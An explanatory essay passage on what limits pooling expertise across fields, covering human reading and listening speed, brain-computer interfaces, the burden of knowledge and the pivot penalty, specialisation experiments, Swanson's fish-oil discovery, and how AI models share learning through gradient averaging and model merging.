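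At 238 words a minute, a researcher would need about 420 hours, or ten and a half 40-hour working weeks, to read a thousand papers of 6,000 words each. A home internet connection of 100 megabits a second could deliver the same papers as plain text in about three seconds, but the computer would only have stored them. A program that processed text a thousand times as fast as a person reads would take about 25 minutes to process them.

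Researchers rarely read this way. If each paper has a 250-word abstract, a researcher can read all thousand abstracts in less than 18 hours, then pick out the few papers worth reading in full. This works well when she knows what she is looking for, but badly when the useful fact is a detail on page nine that seemed too minor for the abstract.

### Channel or understanding

People might communicate slowly because words reach them slowly, or because they need time to understand them. A faster channel would help only with the first problem.

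The eyes certainly limit reading speed. A reader's eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second, take in seven or eight letters clearly, and jump to the next. Brysbaert quotes a rough calculation that four such stops a second, at seven letters each, allow about 280 words a minute, which is close to people's actual reading speed. Brysbaert also cites a review of speed reading in which the psychologist Keith Rayner and colleagues concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

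Experimenters can remove eye movements from reading by showing the words one after another in the same place. According to Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*, the fastest confirmed reading with comprehension under these conditions is no more than 800 words a minute. This suggests that some readers could go faster if their eyes did not have to move. But 800 is a laboratory maximum and 238 is an average, so eye movements can't be assumed to explain the whole difference.

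Listening needs no eye movements, yet it seems to have a similar speed limit to reading. In 1982 the reading researcher Ronald Carver presented 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute, some as recordings and some as text. People understood less of each passage as the speed went up, and the amount they understood per minute peaked at about 300 words a minute for both listening and reading. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a more recent study, also found that people's silent reading rate is very close to their most efficient listening rate. If listening and reading have the same limit, the cause is probably something they share, such as the time it takes to understand language. But the evidence is mixed. An earlier experiment that Brysbaert describes found that the best speed was 300 words a minute for reading but only 200 for listening.

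Brysbaert also cites an experiment by King and Behnke that separates hearing from understanding more directly. When they sped up a recorded lecture, comprehension fell as soon as the recording was faster than the original. Yet listeners could still answer questions about a series of numbers and letters played at nearly twice the normal speed. They could hear the faster speech, but they needed more time to follow an argument than to remember a list.

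People also read more slowly when they want more from a text. Carver estimated 650 words a minute for finding a particular word, 300 for ordinary reading, 200 for learning the material and 138 for memorising it. Brysbaert's results suggest the figure for ordinary reading is too high, and the others may be too. But if people can scan a page at anything like 650 words a minute, eye movement is not what slows them to 200 when they study. At 200 words a minute, the thousand papers would take 500 hours.

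People also read more slowly when the text is difficult. In one test, students looked for an out-of-place word in each of a series of short paragraphs written for 11- or 12-year-olds, and they covered about 309 words a minute. In two similar tests with university-level text, students covered about 212 words a minute in one and between 130 and 154 in the other. The out-of-place words may also have been harder to spot in the university-level text, which could explain some of the difference.

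Conversation is a partial exception, because listeners could take in some speech faster than speakers usually produce it. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute, but comprehension stays fairly good up to about 275. Speech at that rate would save less than half the listening time, and the speaker would still have to work out what to say.

The structure of language may also reflect a limit on processing. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* (Futrell and Hahn, 2025) measures how much a listener must keep track of from earlier sounds to predict later ones. Futrell and Hahn scrambled the sounds within words from 61 languages, turning "fasted", for example, into something like "sefdat". In every language, the real words required less tracking than the scrambled ones. They found similar results for grammar and word order, and concluded that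 languages have adapted to people's limited capacity for prediction. Their study did not measure speed, so it is only indirect evidence that understanding limits how fast people communicate.

If understanding is the main limit, people would gain much less from a faster link than Hinton's figures suggest. AI systems could still have a large advantage, but much of it would come from processing text quickly once it arrives.

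### A direct link to the brain

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it, usually through implanted electrodes. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink exists to create a fast link between brains and computers, because typing is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second through such a link, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

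In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) asks how much such a link could gain. The essay, which presents no new experiments, distinguishes between the signals an interface can record, the information a computer can extract from them, and what a person means to express. More electrodes would increase the signals recorded. But a person's brain may prepare several words before the person settles on one, and a computer that transmitted all of them would not be reporting what the person wanted to say.

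Jiang expects large early gains, especially for people with paralysis, who could bypass damaged nerves. After that, the limit would increasingly be how fast a person forms and confirms intentions. Sending skills into a brain would also be hard. A pianist's technique depends on the shape of her hands, her muscles and her hearing, so her brain activity would not fit another player's body.

Unlike Zheng and Meister, Jiang leaves open whether people have a faster stream of thought that they cannot express. All existing measurements come from behaviour, and a stream that never affects behaviour would not show up in them. Jiang also deliberately leaves aside whether an interface could write facts and concepts directly into the brain. That case matters most for pooling expertise, because a physician who wanted to know what an engineer knows would need such an interface.

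### A chain of learners

Even if people cannot take in information much faster, small improvements in communication might add up over many generations. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) tests this with a mathematical model in which each learner sees a little evidence and passes on what it believes.

In a hypothetical example, a large bag of balls is 70% red, 20% blue and 10% green, and the learners have to estimate these shares.

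1. The first learner starts with a count of one for each colour, written (1, 1, 1), which means that it has no idea of the shares.
2. It draws one ball and adds one to that colour's count. If the ball is red, the counts become (2, 1, 1), and its estimate for red is two out of four, or 50%.
3. It sends its counts to a learner in the next generation through a channel with a limited rate, which may change them on the way.
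4. The new learner treats whatever counts arrive as its own starting point, draws one ball, and passes on the result.

If nothing changed in transmission, the twentieth learner would know as much as one person who had drawn 20 balls. Typical counts would be (15, 5, 3), which would put red at 65%. Prystawski and colleagues score each belief by how much probability it gives to the true shares, so a learner that is confident and wrong scores poorly.

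The channel is always the best possible one for its rate. For each rate R, Prystawski and colleagues calculated the channel with the lowest average distortion:

D(R) = min E[d(sent, received)], subject to I(sent; received) ≤ R

d measures how much the received belief differs from the one sent, E is the average over possible beliefs and the channel's random errors, and I is the number of bits that get through per message. With counts from 1 to 20 for each colour, there are 8,000 possible beliefs, so about 13 bits are enough to send any of them exactly.

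**Below about 7 bits a message, later generations do worse than the first.** At zero bits, the message carries no information about the sender's belief, and the receiver nearly always starts from (4, 4, 4). These are the counts a learner would have after drawing three balls of each colour, even though nobody has drawn them. If the new learner then draws a red ball, its estimate for red rises only to five out of 13, or 38%, compared with 50% for a first learner who draws the same ball. After 20 generations, chains that pass on two or three bits do worse than chains that pass on zero. Elsewhere, Prystawski and colleagues say communication starts to beat learning alone at about 6 bits.

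**Between about 7.5 and 10 bits, many chains improve for a while and then stop.** The channel carries some beliefs accurately but almost never carries others. When a learner reaches a belief that is hard to send, the next learner gets a vaguer or less accurate version, and the progress is lost.

Above about 9 or 10 bits, extra capacity makes almost no difference, because learners already improve steadily and nearly as fast as they would with perfect communication. Near the lower thresholds, a fraction of a bit can determine whether knowledge keeps growing.

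Prystawski and colleagues also prove a general limit. Suppose the learners are trying to identify the right answer among N equally likely candidates. The chance that the last learner gets it wrong is at least

1 − (min(C, E) + 1) / log₂ N

In this formula, C is the total number of bits passed from learner to learner, and E is the number of bits the learners have about the answer, counting what the first one knew at the start and everything they observe. With 1,024 candidates, log₂ N is 10. If E is only 4 bits, the chance of a wrong answer is at least 1 − 5/10, or one half, even if the learners communicate perfectly, because they have too little evidence.

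#### What the model says about people and machines

Someone who expects a lot from AI can point to the steep middle part of the curve, where slightly better communication has large effects over many generations. AI copies that exchanged exact weights would presumably be well past that part. People might still be on the plateau for some kinds of knowledge. A baker's feel for dough is like a belief that the channel rarely transmits, so a better way to pass it on could help a great deal.

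A sceptic can point to the flat part at the top of the curve. Human knowledge has been growing for thousands of years, which suggests that speech and writing are already good enough for much of it. The video game players Tessler and colleagues studied made steady progress by passing on a few sentences. For knowledge like that, the formula suggests that people would gain more from new observations than from a faster channel.

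We cannot tell from the model which of them is right about science. Its thresholds are in bits per message, for messages about three proportions, and Prystawski and colleagues say the exact numbers depend on the task. A scientific theory is far more complicated than the contents of a bag, so the roughly 36,000 bits in a 6,000-word paper, at one bit a character, do not put scientists thousands of times above the threshold. The 7 bits also cannot be compared with a reading rate of 24 bits a second, because a person who needs to send a longer message can take more time.

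The learners also differ from people in ways that affect the result. They cannot ignore a misleading message, whereas a person who gets bad advice can start again from her own experience. Prystawski and colleagues expect that real animals would also fall back on their own experience when communication is poor. In a variant where learners chose successful teachers, the chains could partly make up for a low channel rate. The learners also only refine one estimate, while inventors often combine existing things.

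For work across disciplines, the biggest limitation is that every learner draws from the same bag and receives a message from somebody who has been working on the same problem. An engineer and a physician have drawn from different bags, and each may not know that the other has anything useful to say.

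## Whether the time needed to learn a field limits work across fields

An engineer who wants to use what physicians know could study medicine, but few engineers have the years to spare. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2009) argues that this problem gets worse as knowledge grows. Newcomers have to learn much of a field's existing knowledge before they can add to it, and each discovery may give the next generation more to learn. Jones calls this growing amount the burden of knowledge. People can train for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower part of the field, which means they need colleagues' help to carry out their ideas.

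Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. An engineer called Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, so they needed him too.

### Jones's model

Jones pictures the knowledge behind an area such as aircraft or drugs as a circle. The circle for aircraft includes fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science, and each innovator learns a slice of it. A team can carry out an idea only if its members' slices cover the whole circle.

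cost of education = (b × D)^ε

smallest possible team = 1 / b, rounded up to a whole number

Here D is the amount of knowledge in the circle and b is the share of it that one innovator learns. The positive number ε sets how steeply the cost rises as the innovator learns more.

Suppose an area contains 20 textbooks' worth of knowledge and each innovator learns five. Each covers a quarter of the area, so a team needs four people to cover all of it. The area later grows to 40 textbooks. Newcomers who still learned only five would each cover an eighth and need teams of eight. If they study longer and learn eight, they each cover a fifth and need teams of five. They have then trained longer, specialised more narrowly and formed larger teams than the generation before.

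Innovators in the model choose to learn more over time because a growing population gives them a larger market for their inventions. Their expertise narrows only if the circle grows faster than the amount they are willing to learn.

In Jones's model, forming a team takes no time or effort, and somebody can always supply knowledge the team lacks. But Jones assumes that people with broader knowledge have ideas more often, partly because they have more to combine, so narrow expertise still slows innovation. Optimists about AI assume much the same about a machine trained on the literature of every field. The assumption is plausible, but Jones doesn't test it with his data.

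The model also offers an explanation for why productivity did not grow any faster during the twentieth century, even though the number of researchers rose enormously. Jones argues that each researcher achieved less because of the burden of knowledge. A rival explanation is that people find the easy ideas first. Both have a similar effect in his growth equation, so growth figures alone cannot separate them. The difference matters for AI because a machine that learned quickly would escape the burden but would still have the harder ideas left to find.

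### The patent evidence

Jones looked for signs of the burden in US patents. The records include the names of the inventors of 2.1 million patents granted between 1975 and 1999, but not their ages. He searched a public website for their birth dates and found them for about 56,000 inventors, who were not a random sample.

To compare areas of technology, he also needed a measure of how much knowledge lay behind each patent, so he counted the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back through the records.

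| Measure | Change over time | Patents with more knowledge behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | Rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999 | Larger teams |
| Age at first patent | Rose by about 0.66 years a decade | Almost no difference |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes field between patents | Fell by about 6% a decade, 1975–1993 | Lower |

Jones measured changes of field only for people who invented alone, because someone in a team might patent in a new field that only a colleague had learned. He also counted only pairs of patents that an inventor applied for within three years of each other, because the records would otherwise miss many of the slower changes near the end of the period.

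Surprisingly, in 31 of 36 areas of technology, the average inventor's first patent came at about 29, whether it was for furniture or for nuclear and X-ray equipment. Jones explains this by how people choose careers. Areas that take a lot of learning attract fewer people, so those who enter them face less competition. People keep moving towards the better opportunities until an innovator can expect the same income in every area. The same amount of education is then worthwhile in every area, so people in areas with more to learn specialise more narrowly instead of studying longer. Another possible reason for the similar ages is that universities award degrees after a fixed number of years, however much there is to know.

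None of these figures measures learning directly. Teams may have grown because equipment became more expensive, and people may start inventing later because they spend longer looking for a permanent job. However, team size rose in all 36 areas, so equipment costs would have to explain the growth in furniture as well as in drugs. Larger teams also tended to cite fewer patents directly, so it is unlikely that their patents seemed to draw on more knowledge only because more people had added citations.

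### Does the burden always grow?

New theories can make old knowledge unnecessary. The online essay *against the burden of knowledge* gives the example of astronomy after Copernicus. Nobody needed to master Ptolemy's older, intricate system of circles upon circles to make the next improvement, which was to replace circular orbits with ellipses. Similarly, modern chemists don't have to study alchemy.

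This is a good objection to the idea that people must learn everything their predecessors knew. But a new theory doesn't necessarily replace the old evidence. Johannes Kepler, who proposed that planets move in ellipses, relied on Tycho Brahe's years of observations. If Jones's measures do reflect the burden of knowledge, replacement was also too slow to offset the growth of new knowledge in most areas of technology in the late twentieth century.

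*Beginner's Charm* (2025) reports that teams full of beginners change the direction of their field more often than other teams do, across disciplines, periods and team sizes. This is another challenge to the idea that people need years of study before they can contribute much. Beginners may benefit from not yet having absorbed their field's assumptions, but the projects most likely to change a field may also attract more beginners.

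These studies measure how "disruptive" a paper is. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that researchers used such a measure to study the careers of 12.5 million scientists. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the earlier work it built on. This measure suits work across fields less well than discoveries that make older work obsolete, because a paper that usefully joins two fields gives later researchers a reason to cite earlier work from both.

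Experience may even help people combine knowledge. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* reports that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, tend to produce more disruptive work, while those with older scientists, such as the United States and Japan, are more likely to integrate and recombine existing knowledge. Countries differ in many other ways, but the pattern fits Jones's assumption that people need to know a lot before they can combine much of it.

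### What happens when researchers change fields

Jones's patent data show that inventors changed fields less often, but not how well they did when they changed. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues, including Jones, found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. They called this the pivot penalty.

The main analysis covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015, according to Nature Asia (2025). Researchers who made large moves found it harder to publish. The papers they did publish received fewer citations and were less likely to be among the most cited 5%. Hill and colleagues found the penalty across different fields, career stages, and collaboration and funding arrangements.

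The Covid-19 pandemic is a useful comparison because researchers from many fields began studying it at once. Papers about Covid generally had a high impact because people badly wanted the information. Even so, researchers whose earlier work was further from the subject had much less impact than those whose work was closer. Lack of interest in the subject cannot explain the difference. Newcomers may have had less impact because they had little time to learn, but they also had fewer contacts and less of a reputation in the field.

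Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* adds that the penalty has become more noticeable over time. A growing burden of knowledge would have that effect, because each year newcomers to a field would have more to catch up on.

### Combining fields without leaving home

Researchers can work across fields without leaving their own. In 2013 Brian Uzzi, Jones and two colleagues studied which journals appeared together in the reference lists of scientific papers. Some pairs appeared together very often, and others much less often than expected by chance. The papers most likely to become highly cited drew mainly on the common pairs but included a few unusual ones.

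This need not conflict with the pivot penalty. A chemist who moves into economics no longer knows her subject better than her readers do, but one who borrows a single economic method for her work in chemistry still does, and the method may be new to other chemists. An AI system that knew both subjects well would not have to give up expertise in either, although it would still have to work out which method was worth borrowing.

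Interdisciplinary researchers seem to publish less but attract more attention, as the sociologist Erin Leahey and her colleagues reported in *Prominent but Less Productive* (2017). The lower output could come from the time needed to learn a second field, the effort of working with people who use different terms and methods, or difficulty getting papers past reviewers.

Interdisciplinary work is also harder to fund. In 2016, Lindell Bromham and two colleagues examined applications to the Australian Research Council and found that the more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to win a grant.

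#### Reviewers and careers

Some of these penalties would remain even if learning took no time. A reviewer may mark down a good proposal because half of it lies outside her field or because she has never heard of the applicant. She may also correctly judge that the applicant doesn't know enough. Success rates don't distinguish between these reasons. Faster learning would improve applicants' knowledge, but it would not make reviewers more willing to fund unfamiliar work.

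Career pressure can also discourage researchers from changing fields. A junior researcher who must find a permanent job within five years has a reason to stay where people know her work, even if she could learn another field in a week. According to Academica, *Nature* responded to the study of the pivot penalty with an editorial calling for rewards for people who explore new fields.

Faster tools may not lead to bolder work while such pressures remain. *Risky Business*, an article from FQxI, which funds research on foundational questions in physics, describes a study in which James Evans and colleagues analysed 41 million papers. Authors who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who did not, and their careers advanced faster. But AI tools favoured well-established fields over new ideas. This may be because established fields have more data for the tools to work on, in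 which case changing career incentives would only partly help.

### When it pays to specialise

People may also specialise for reasons unrelated to how long a skill takes to learn. In an expensive restaurant, one cook makes the sauces and another roasts the meat, while in a burger restaurant each cook may do every job. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) ask which arrangement is faster. Griffiths, whose three limits explain much of human specialisation, is a co-author.

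Their answer depends on bottlenecks, which are parts of a task that two workers cannot do at the same time. A kitchen with one pot has a bottleneck, and so does a kitchen with a passage too narrow for two people. For a pair of workers who can each do the whole task, they estimate the speed-up over one worker as

S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)

Each f is the share of the total time that one part of the task takes. The matching s is 2 if both workers can work on that part at the same time and 1 if they can't.

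Suppose two cooks make soup, spending half the time fetching and serving and half cooking. With one pot, S is 1 / (0.5/2 + 0.5/1), or about 1.33, so adding the second cook makes the work only a third faster. With two pots, S is 2, because neither cook has to wait for the other. Mieczkowski and colleagues predict that pairs will be generalists when S is high and will divide the work when it is low, for example with one cook bringing onions while the other serves.

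The researchers tested this on pairs of computer programs in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. The programs learned by trial and error, and both received the same reward for each soup delivered. The researchers compared how often each program did each job and scored the difference from 0 (the same mixture of jobs) to 1 (no jobs in common).

The first experiment used 3,200 kitchens with different layouts, equipment and recipes. Programs specialised less in kitchens where the formula predicted a large speed-up (a moderate correlation of about −0.49). They also specialised more in bigger kitchens, even after Mieczkowski and colleagues allowed for bottlenecks, so a second experiment kept all the kitchens the same size. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the formula was right about 91% of the time in predicting whether a pair would specialise.

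A third experiment increased the number of situations the programs had to learn to handle, without enlarging the kitchen. The programs became more specialised as the learning got harder. In *A Normative Account of Specialization*, a conference abstract on the same work, Mieczkowski and colleagues note that this happened even where generalists would in theory have been more efficient. They suggest that specialising reduces how much each program has to learn.

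#### People and machines compared

In 2026 the group added human players. *Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* covers seven large experiments with pairs of people and pairs of programs. The people had to coordinate on tasks they had not seen before, and the effect of bottlenecks on their behaviour closely matched the predictions. The programs, which had plenty of practice, arrived at similar solutions.

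The programs differed from people in two ways. The training method sometimes biased the programs, so they did not always settle on the arrangement the principle predicted. In other cases, they got around a bottleneck by timing their movements so precisely that both could work as generalists, which human pairs could not do.

These experiments weaken the idea that machines would have no reason to specialise. Two AI systems that share one microscope may do better if only one of them uses it. But specialising in a job is different from having specialised knowledge. The system that doesn't use the microscope could still know everything about it, whereas a human cook who has spent twenty years on sauces may never have learned to roast. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) also reports tests on groups of artificial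 agents, in which neither specialists nor generalists were best at everything.

The third *Overcooked* experiment is closer to Jones's problem because it concerns the difficulty of learning. It shows that this difficulty can affect machines as it affects people when they must learn a task from nothing. A language model already trained on many subjects doesn't start from nothing, though adding a large new subject may still take a lot of training.

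#### How much faster learning could save

Mieczkowski and colleagues adapted their formula from Amdahl's law, which calculates how much faster a computer program finishes when only part of it is sped up. Similarly, faster learning shortens only the part of a research project spent learning. Suppose a cross-field project takes two years, including six months to learn the second field. A system that learned the field instantly would still need 18 months for the rest of the work. If learning took 18 of the 24 months, the system would need only six.

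Faster learning could also make people attempt projects they now consider hopeless. Someone who would need ten years to learn a second field never starts, so patents and papers don't show what she might have found.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described a connection involving Raynaud's disease that researchers seemed to have missed for years. In people with the disease, cold or stress narrows the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes, and the fingers and toes turn white and numb.

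One group of papers dealt with the effects of eating fish oil, which makes blood flow more easily, relaxes blood vessels, and makes platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, less likely to stick together. In one of these papers, von Schacky and Weber traced part of the effect on platelets to one omega-3 fatty acid in the oil.

Another group of papers dealt with Raynaud's disease. Patients tended to have thicker blood, stickier platelets and blood vessels that narrowed too readily. Anyone who read both groups of papers could see that fish oil might help, but researchers writing on one subject did not cite work on the other. Swanson found no published paper that connected the two. He called such facts "undiscovered public knowledge" because each half was already in print.

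The general pattern has three parts:

1. A affects B. Fish oil makes platelets less sticky and blood thinner.
2. B affects C. Sticky platelets and thick blood make Raynaud's disease worse.
3. Therefore A may affect C. Fish oil may relieve Raynaud's disease.

The conclusion is only a possibility, because the oil may change the blood too little to matter, or thick blood may accompany the disease without making it worse. Similarly, aspirin lowers the fever that comes with flu but does not cure the flu.

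*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes an early test of fish oil, which soon followed. Doctors randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was taking which. Those in the fish-oil group took 12 capsules a day. Fish oil delayed attacks in people who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease. The trial was small, so the results are encouraging but don't prove that the treatment works.

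Fish oil helps blood vessels respond when they are short of blood, which gave the doctors their own reason to try it. So they could have thought of the trial without Swanson, and the gap might have closed within a few years anyway.

#### What the case says about learning time

Swanson was not a physician, and he only needed to read some of the papers in each group and notice that both mentioned the same changes in the blood. A Raynaud's specialist with years of medical training would still have missed the connection without reading about fish oil. The difficulty was that nobody had a reason to read both groups of papers. Hoff and Mazor had a different problem with the microprocessor, because they knew what was missing but needed Faggin's expertise to supply it.

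A machine that reads quickly has an obvious advantage in cases like Swanson's, where the missing connection can be stated in a sentence and both halves of it have already been published. The advantage would be smaller where the second field consists largely of practical skill, or where someone has to run a trial.

#### How many such gaps there are

One case proves that such gaps exist, but it gives almost no information about how many are worth finding. Suppose researchers have described 50 effects of fish oil on the body, and each effect also appears in papers on 100 diseases. That makes 5,000 chains from fish oil to a disease, some of which lead to the same disease. One would expect to see Swanson's discovery whether fish oil helps with a hundred of those diseases or only with Raynaud's.

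The case is also famous because it worked. People are less likely to remember an equally promising chain that came to nothing. To estimate the number of valuable gaps, someone would have to test a random sample of unconnected chains and count the failures as well as the successes. Programs can now search for the chains, but a longer list of candidates doesn't show what share would survive a trial.

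## Whether models can share what they have learned directly

However quickly a model reads, it needs computing time to learn each new field, and a second model needs as much again unless the first could pass on what it learned. Engineers have tried three ways of doing this. Copies of a model can average the changes to their weights while they train, engineers can merge models that have already specialised, or one model can pass its internal states to another while both work on a problem.

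### Averaging changes during training

Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the program calculates how a small increase in each weight would affect the model's prediction error on a batch of text. This list of numbers is called the gradient, and the program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. When n copies train in parallel, each one gets a different batch, and they all take the same step:

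new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here g₁ is the gradient from the first copy's batch, g₂ the gradient from the second's, and so on, and η sets the size of the step.

As in Hinton's example, the copies start out identical and stay compatible because they all apply the same averaged change. If the batches are the same size, the averaged gradient is exactly what a single model would calculate from all the batches together. A thousand copies therefore reach the same weights as one model trained on batches a thousand times as large, but in less time.

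Averaging also dilutes what each copy learns. Suppose only one batch in a thousand mentions that a certain flower grows on copper-rich soil, and the other batches have no effect on the weights needed to store that fact. The averaged change to those weights is then a thousandth of the change calculated by the copy that processed that batch. Developers can take larger steps with larger batches, and the fact may come up again later, but processing a fact once in one copy does not automatically store it in the others.

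Copies can take many training steps between averages. In federated averaging, an older method for learning from data spread over many phones or hospitals, each copy does this on its own data, and then a server averages the weights. If copies average every 500 steps instead of every step, they send a five-hundredth as much data. But their weights diverge between averages, and if they diverge too far, the averaged model may work worse than any of the copies.

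### Merging finished specialists

Model merging goes further and averages only once, after the training is over. Suppose developers take a general model with weights θ₀ and train one copy on chemistry and another on law. The chemistry specialist's weights are θ₀ + τA and the law specialist's are θ₀ + τB, where τA and τB are lists of the changes that training made. The merged model is

θ₀ + λ(τA + τB)

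where λ sets how much of the changes to keep. With λ = 0.5, this is the plain average of the two specialists. Before 2025, researchers were already averaging models in this way, which they called a "model soup", and adding lists of changes, which they called "task arithmetic".

In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) explains why adding the changes can work. If each specialist takes a single step from the shared base, their changes are −ηgA and −ηgB. These sum to −η(gA + gB), which is the step the base model would have taken if it had trained on both subjects at once. After many steps this is only approximately true, because each specialist calculates gradients from weights the other never had.

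#### When the changes conflict

A made-up case with three weights shows what can go wrong:

| Weight | Base | Chemistry change | Law change | Merged, λ = 0.5 | Merged, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only chemistry changes it | 1.0 | +0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Both change it the same way | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| They change it in opposite ways | 2.0 | +0.6 | −0.5 | 2.05 | 2.1 |

With λ = 1, the merged model keeps all of the first change but applies the second twice. With λ = 0.5, it applies the second once but loses half of the first. Neither setting helps with the third weight. It should be 2.6 for chemistry and 1.5 for law, but the merged value stays close to the base model's value.

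Several methods reduce such conflicts. TIES discards the smallest changes, then picks the dominant direction for each weight and ignores changes in the other direction. In the example, chemistry's +0.6 outweighs law's −0.5, so TIES sets the third weight to 2.6 and discards law's change. DARE drops a random share of each specialist's changes and scales up the rest to compensate, so that fewer changes conflict.

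#### Networks with different starting points

These methods need a common base, as two tiny networks illustrate. Each has two positive inputs, x and y. In one network, the first neuron picks up x, the second picks up y, and the output is the first minus the second. The other has the same neurons in the opposite order, so its output is the second minus the first. If x is 3 and y is 1, both networks give 2.

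Averaging the two networks' weights produces a network in which each neuron receives half of x and half of y. The weights from the neurons to the output were +1 and −1 in one network and −1 and +1 in the other, so they average to zero. The averaged network therefore outputs 0 for every input, even though the two original networks always gave the same output as each other.

Ten neurons can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, and training from a random start may arrive at any of them. Researchers can find neurons that do similar jobs in two networks, reorder one network to match the other, and then average the two networks. Crisostomi developed a method that does this for several networks at once. It is designed so that matching the first network's neurons to the second's, the second's to the third's, and the third's back to the first's returns every neuron to where it began. But if two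 networks have learned different things, some neurons have no good match.

Merging can fail even when two models come from the same base model. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat. Both come from Meta's Llama 2, but merging them made performance much worse. The paper attributes such failures to differences in how related models split text into tokens and in their design details.

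### How much skill survives

He and colleagues tested eight merging methods on eight base models with between 2 and 9 billion weights. They trained five specialists from each base model, one each in mathematics, coding, languages, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. They divided the merged model's score in each area by the specialist's score and averaged the results. If a merged model scored 72% in mathematics where the specialist scored 80%, and 40% in coding where the specialist scored 50%, it would have kept 0.9 of the mathematics score and 0.8 of the coding score, or 0.85 on average.

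Merging worked better with stronger base models. The two best methods were versions of the same technique, which finds the small regions of the network where each specialist's skill is concentrated and copies only those regions into the base model. But when the skills did not conflict and the training data were reasonably balanced, a model trained on all five areas together still did better in those areas than the merged models.

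One reason may be that some skills benefit from training on other subjects. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) describes merging five specialist models. Those not trained in coding scored close to zero on a coding test. The coding specialist did much better, but a model trained on all the subjects together did considerably better still. Merging could hardly close that gap, since none of the specialists had the missing skill. The best merging method averaged 0.582 over all the tests, compared with 0.565 for TIES, so better formulas seem to bring only modest gains.

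#### More specialists and larger models

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, examined 10,866 merged models, built on base models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They trained nine specialists from each base, covering five branches of mathematics, three sciences and coding, and tried different combinations of them. They measured the loss, which is the average of −log p over a text the model has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. The results closely fit the formula

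loss = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

where N is the size of the base model and k is the number of specialists. L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches as more specialists join, A sets how much there is to gain, and b is a small correction. If b is zero, the second specialist lowers the loss by A/2 and the ninth lowers it by only A/72. In the experiments, five specialists brought about 85% of the improvement available from nine.

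Larger models did better at every stage. With nine specialists merged, the average loss was 0.739 for the smallest base model and 0.430 for one with 32 billion weights. At that larger size, the four merging methods differed by at most about 2% once eight specialists were merged.

The specialists share a fixed total influence on the merged model, so each one's share shrinks as others join. These curves therefore don't necessarily show nine bodies of knowledge accumulating in one model. In Wang and colleagues' theory, the floor is roughly the loss of a base model that has received the average of all the specialists' changes, and adding specialists helps by bringing the merged model closer to that average. Averaging preserves changes that many specialists share better than changes that only one made. All nine specialists also learned from solutions written by the same model, DeepSeek-R1, so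 some of the improvement may come from a shared way of setting out an answer. When Wang and colleagues ran ordinary tests of ability on two other base models, scores rose until about three specialists had been merged and then levelled off.

#### Problems that need both skills

For pooling expertise, it matters more whether a merged model can do something that neither of the original models could do well. To test this, Crisostomi merged models specialised in mathematics with models specialised in a language such as Japanese, and gave the merged models mathematical word problems translated into that language. The merged models beat both originals by 10–20%.

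His method tries many settings for the merge, keeps those that score best and varies them to produce new ones. Scoring every candidate on a full test would take a lot of computation, so the method uses a technique from school examinations that estimates ability from a few well-chosen questions. This reduces the computation needed for evaluation by a factor of up to 50.

The result is good evidence that two merged skills can work together. However, a model can solve such a problem by first understanding the Japanese and then doing the arithmetic. Noticing that a fact about fish oil is relevant to a disease of the blood vessels is a different kind of task, because the model isn't told which two facts to use.

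Merging has also failed completely. *MergeVLA* (2025) reports an attempt to merge controllers for simulated robots, each trained on different handling tasks. The standard methods produced only models with a success rate of zero. With only four tasks, over 75% of the weights that mattered were each relevant to only one task. Averaging the parts that control movement gave no successes, even when the parts that handle images and language merged perfectly.

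The essay on trade described a hypothetical AI system that masters contract law and sends the relevant weights to the others. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), no published study had yet tested merging for legal specialists. The survey also warns that models trained on the law of different countries may have learned conflicting rules. If one country gives a tenant 14 days to appeal and another gives 28, a model that has averaged the two may be wrong in both countries.

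### Passing on internal states

Latent communication does not change a model's weights. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers transform one after another. The list at any stage is called a hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to calculate a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one. The text shows only the chosen token, so if a model gave 51% to "benign" and 49% to "malignant", and the software picked "benign", a reader couldn't tell that "malignant" was almost as likely.

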